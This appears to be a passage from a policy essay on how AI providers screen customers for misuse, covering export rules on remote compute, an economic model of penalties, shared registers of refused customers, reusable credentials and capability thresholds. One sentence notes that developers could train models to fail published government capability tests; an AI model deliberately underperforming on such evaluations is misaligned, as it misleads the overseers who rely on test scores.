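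The department expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre does not provide this information, that is a warning sign the supplier must resolve before going ahead. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has and access through intermediaries. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule can apply when they use the chips to train or supply models for the restricted companies.

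This rule won't catch many misusers. A host could run Kimi K3 on 64 chips, which would be less than a tenth of the limit if they were H100s, and the rule doesn't cover a criminal gang with no link to a restricted country, however many chips it rents. But data centres that trace their customers' ownership for export control could extend those checks to misuse at a modest extra cost, and so screen some of the people who rent hardware to run open-weight models themselves.

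The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. The department had also supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought its existing powers were not enough.

Neither kind of rule affects someone who already has the weights and enough hardware to run them. Governments have tended not to regulate open-weight models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights but exempted models that anyone could download, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The new chip rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. A duty on hosts could still stop misusers who can't run a large model themselves.

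### Penalties that make screening worse

Obidzinski and Verdier (2026) show in *Regulation of Selection Technologies* that fining providers for serving misusers could make their screening worse. Their main example is a bank that faces fines for serving criminals. In their model, one company sells a superior service and can screen its customers, while many small competitors sell an inferior service to anyone. A leading closed model competing with open-weight alternatives is a reasonable parallel.

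Customers in this model first decide whether to obey the law, then whether to apply for the service. Each knows how much they would gain by breaking the law, how accurate the company's check is and what the service costs. Offenders who apply and get caught pay a fine. Anyone the company refuses, rightly or wrongly, has to use the inferior service.

An accurate check encourages people to comply, because compliance improves their chance of getting the better service. Suppose a security tester can choose whether to get written permission from a system's owner. If the check refuses 90% of testers without permission and 2% of those with it, getting permission raises the chance of access from 10% to 98%. If a harsher check refuses 99% and 40% respectively, permission raises the chance only from 1% to 60%, so fewer testers would get it.

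When the government raises the penalty for each offender the company serves, the company can screen more accurately or raise its price. Obidzinski and Verdier find that its choice depends on how accuracy and price interact. If more accurate screening makes a price rise less profitable, the company passes the larger penalty on to customers through a higher price and screens less accurately. Some honest customers then leave for the inferior service, where nobody screens them and they no longer have a reason to comply.

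If more accurate screening makes a price rise more profitable, a larger penalty can increase both the accuracy of screening and the price. Honest customers may still be worse off, because they pay more and a more sensitive check may refuse more of them by mistake.

Very large penalties can drive away law-abiding customers instead of offenders. In one simulation, the company served everyone when penalties were low, excluded all offenders when they were moderate, and charged so much when they were high that only offenders still bought the service. Offenders in the model are willing to pay more because breaking the law makes them richer. An AI provider is unlikely to end up with only criminals as customers, but a ransomware gang could likewise be willing to pay more for access than a student.

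Obidzinski and Verdier conclude that a regulator may need a second tool besides the penalty. In their numerical example, the best outcome for society was for the company to serve both groups while blocking some offenders, and the penalty alone could not achieve this. Adding a price cap worked better than lowering the fine on offenders, and it also helped honest customers. A penalty for wrongful refusals didn't help in that example because it reduced the company's profit.

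These results depend on having only one company that screens. Competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would make it harder for any of them to pass a penalty on through higher prices. The regulator in the model also discovers every mistake, whereas a real regulator would learn of only a few misusers. It would be strange to aim to admit some offenders when an AI model could help them make a biological weapon. Obidzinski and Verdier agree that excluding all offenders is best when they do enough damage. A regulator could avoid part of the problem by fining providers for skipping a required check, rather than for every misuser who passes one. It would then have to test the checks, or providers might adopt cheap ones that catch nobody.

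### Sharing information about refused customers

Banks deal with repeat applications through credit registers. *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli, 1993) explains when banks would set up these registers. In its model, each bank knows the borrowers in its own town but can't judge people who have just moved there. If it charges all newcomers the same interest rate, the safe ones subsidise the risky ones and may decide not to borrow. Once banks share records, each can judge newcomers as accurately as it judges locals.

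Banks gain more from sharing information about borrowers when many borrowers move, but sharing also helps competitors identify and win over their best customers. Pagano and Jappelli therefore predict more sharing where borrowers are mobile and competition is weak. Each bank that joins a shared register makes it more useful to the others. Sharing lowers the default rate, but it can increase or reduce total lending, since banks lend more to safe borrowers and less to risky ones.

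AI customers can change providers in minutes, so sharing information about them could be very useful, but fierce competition may discourage providers from doing so. A list of refused applicants should be easier to share than a bank's full records, because rivals would learn whom to be wary of without learning who the provider's best customers are.

In the example, a second provider that knew which 29 applicants the first had refused could check them more carefully than the rest. Nearly a third of the 29 are misusers, so each $1 check saves the second provider about $11 even if it bears only 2% of the harm, compared with 36 cents for an ordinary applicant. This assumes the two checks are independent. If the second provider copied the refusals instead, it would save the $1 per check but repeat the first provider's 20 or so wrongful refusals.

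The best recent evidence on sharing comes from Italian motor insurance. In *Competing under Information Heterogeneity*, Cosconati, Xin and colleagues (2026) used contracts from 2013 to 2021 and estimated their model on new customers in the province of Rome. Some insurers predicted drivers' claims much more accurately than others. The less accurate insurers attracted more high-risk drivers, but they also tended to have lower costs.

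Cosconati and colleagues then simulated a central bureau that collected every insurer's estimate of each driver's risk, gave more weight to the accurate insurers and shared the combined estimate with them all. Average premiums fell by 21.6%. Costs fell by €12 per contract because drivers ended up with insurers better suited to them. High-risk drivers, for example, went to companies that handle claims efficiently. Customers gained almost as much as they would have if insurers had known every driver's true risk.

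AI providers shouldn't expect the same savings. Italian insurers are not allowed to reject a driver, so the bureau improved prices and matching without refusing anyone. It also had years of claims to learn from. The study still suggests that companies can benefit from sharing their judgments without exchanging all the data behind them. The insurers with the best predictions lost the most profit, so they would be the ones to resist. A developer that had spent heavily on detecting misusers might be just as reluctant to share its results with a low-priced host.

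AI companies already share some information about threats. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and OpenAI used the forum to warn others about the distillation attempt of July 2026. The June executive order also set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government coordinate repairs to software flaws. None of these arrangements is known to include a register of refused customers.

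Such a register would raise antitrust and privacy problems. A court might treat an agreement between competitors to refuse the same people as an illegal boycott. Providers could reduce that risk by sharing evidence and deciding separately what to do about it. Since 2001, American law has protected banks that tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering, and similar protection could cover AI providers. Trout and colleagues suggest such legal protection for insurers that pool data on AI incidents.

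The privacy objection is harder to answer, because an independent researcher wrongly flagged by one provider could lose access to every leading model at once. Credit registers offer a partial solution. Borrowers in many countries can see their records and correct mistakes, and old entries expire. An AI register could work the same way, but misusers would also learn that a provider had flagged them.

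### Proving identity once

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, but a customer who wants verified access from both has to apply to each. A reusable credential would let a trusted organisation check the customer once and issue a signed digital statement, such as "employed by a licensed laboratory". Any provider could then confirm that the statement was genuine and still valid.

Suppose each customer in the example uses the same credential at five providers. The $1 cost of the check falls to 20 cents per provider, and the 50 cents of friction falls to 10 cents. Wrongful refusals still cost 20 cents, so the total falls from $1.70 to 50 cents. Screening is then worthwhile for a provider that bears at least 2.8% of the harm, down from 9.4%. These costs don't fall for customers who use only one provider.

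Governments are building some of the infrastructure for screening anyway. EU law requires member states to offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallets should let people prove a single fact, such as their age or a professional qualification, without handing over a copy of their passport. That would reduce one of the main privacy drawbacks of screening.

Universities are an obvious source of credentials for researchers, but relying on them would exclude some people. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give researchers access to AI models or computing power, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that five accepted only certain types of institution. A legitimate researcher who works independently, or at a small foreign laboratory that no provider recognises, may have nobody to vouch for them. Allowing professional bodies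 and established colleagues to vouch for applicants would help, but a misuser could then try to deceive any of them.

Customers may also need approval from their own institution. Lavinda had won 25 places on an AI plan for a scientific team, but the university required its own review even of free AI tools. After 18 days, the only response to the request was an automated ticket. In a case like this, a provider could cut its own check to a few minutes without making access much quicker, though one case can't show how common such delays are. A credential that also recorded the university's permission could remove the second delay, if someone at the university were responsible for granting that permission.

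A stolen or fraudulently obtained credential would do far more damage than a compromised account at one provider because it would give access to every participating provider. The issuer has to be able to cancel a credential quickly, and tying it to a physical security key would make it harder to steal or lend. Providers would still need to monitor what verified customers do.

If one company issued most credentials, it could charge high fees and see which providers each customer applied to. Governments could prevent this by requiring providers to accept credentials from several issuers. Cryptographic methods can also let a provider confirm a credential without telling the issuer where the customer used it. Complete anonymity would make it harder to ban someone who misuses a model, so the system would need a way to recognise a returning customer, at least within one provider.

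### Checking only for dangerous capabilities

Providers can also make screening cheaper by checking fewer customers. In the earlier example, the provider sold most customers a limited model and had to check only 60 of the 1,000. Each check was worth the cost if the provider bore at least about 0.6% of the harm. The total cost of screening, including friction and wrongful refusals, fell from about $1,700 to $100. This is the only one of the five remedies that leading providers have already adopted on a large scale, through their verified tiers.

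A law could draw the same line. The June executive order applies to models above a threshold of hacking ability, regardless of who makes them or what they cost to train. A screening law with a similar threshold would exempt most small companies, since few of them sell models that capable. It would still cover a small host that offered a powerful open-weight model, which is the kind of competitor that threatens screening.

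Someone has to set the threshold, and the government keeps its own tests secret. If it published the exact questions, developers could train their models to fail them, but officials could still publish the general standard and tell each developer how its model scored. The order already allows them to share assessments with developers.

The restrictions also have to change as downloadable models catch up. Providers and regulators could review each restriction whenever a stronger open-weight model appears, and drop it unless the check still stops people who couldn't run that model themselves. New closed models will bring new abilities that need checks. A fixed list of restricted subjects would gradually become less useful, and a biologist might still have to prove her identity to get answers that anyone could get from a downloadable model.
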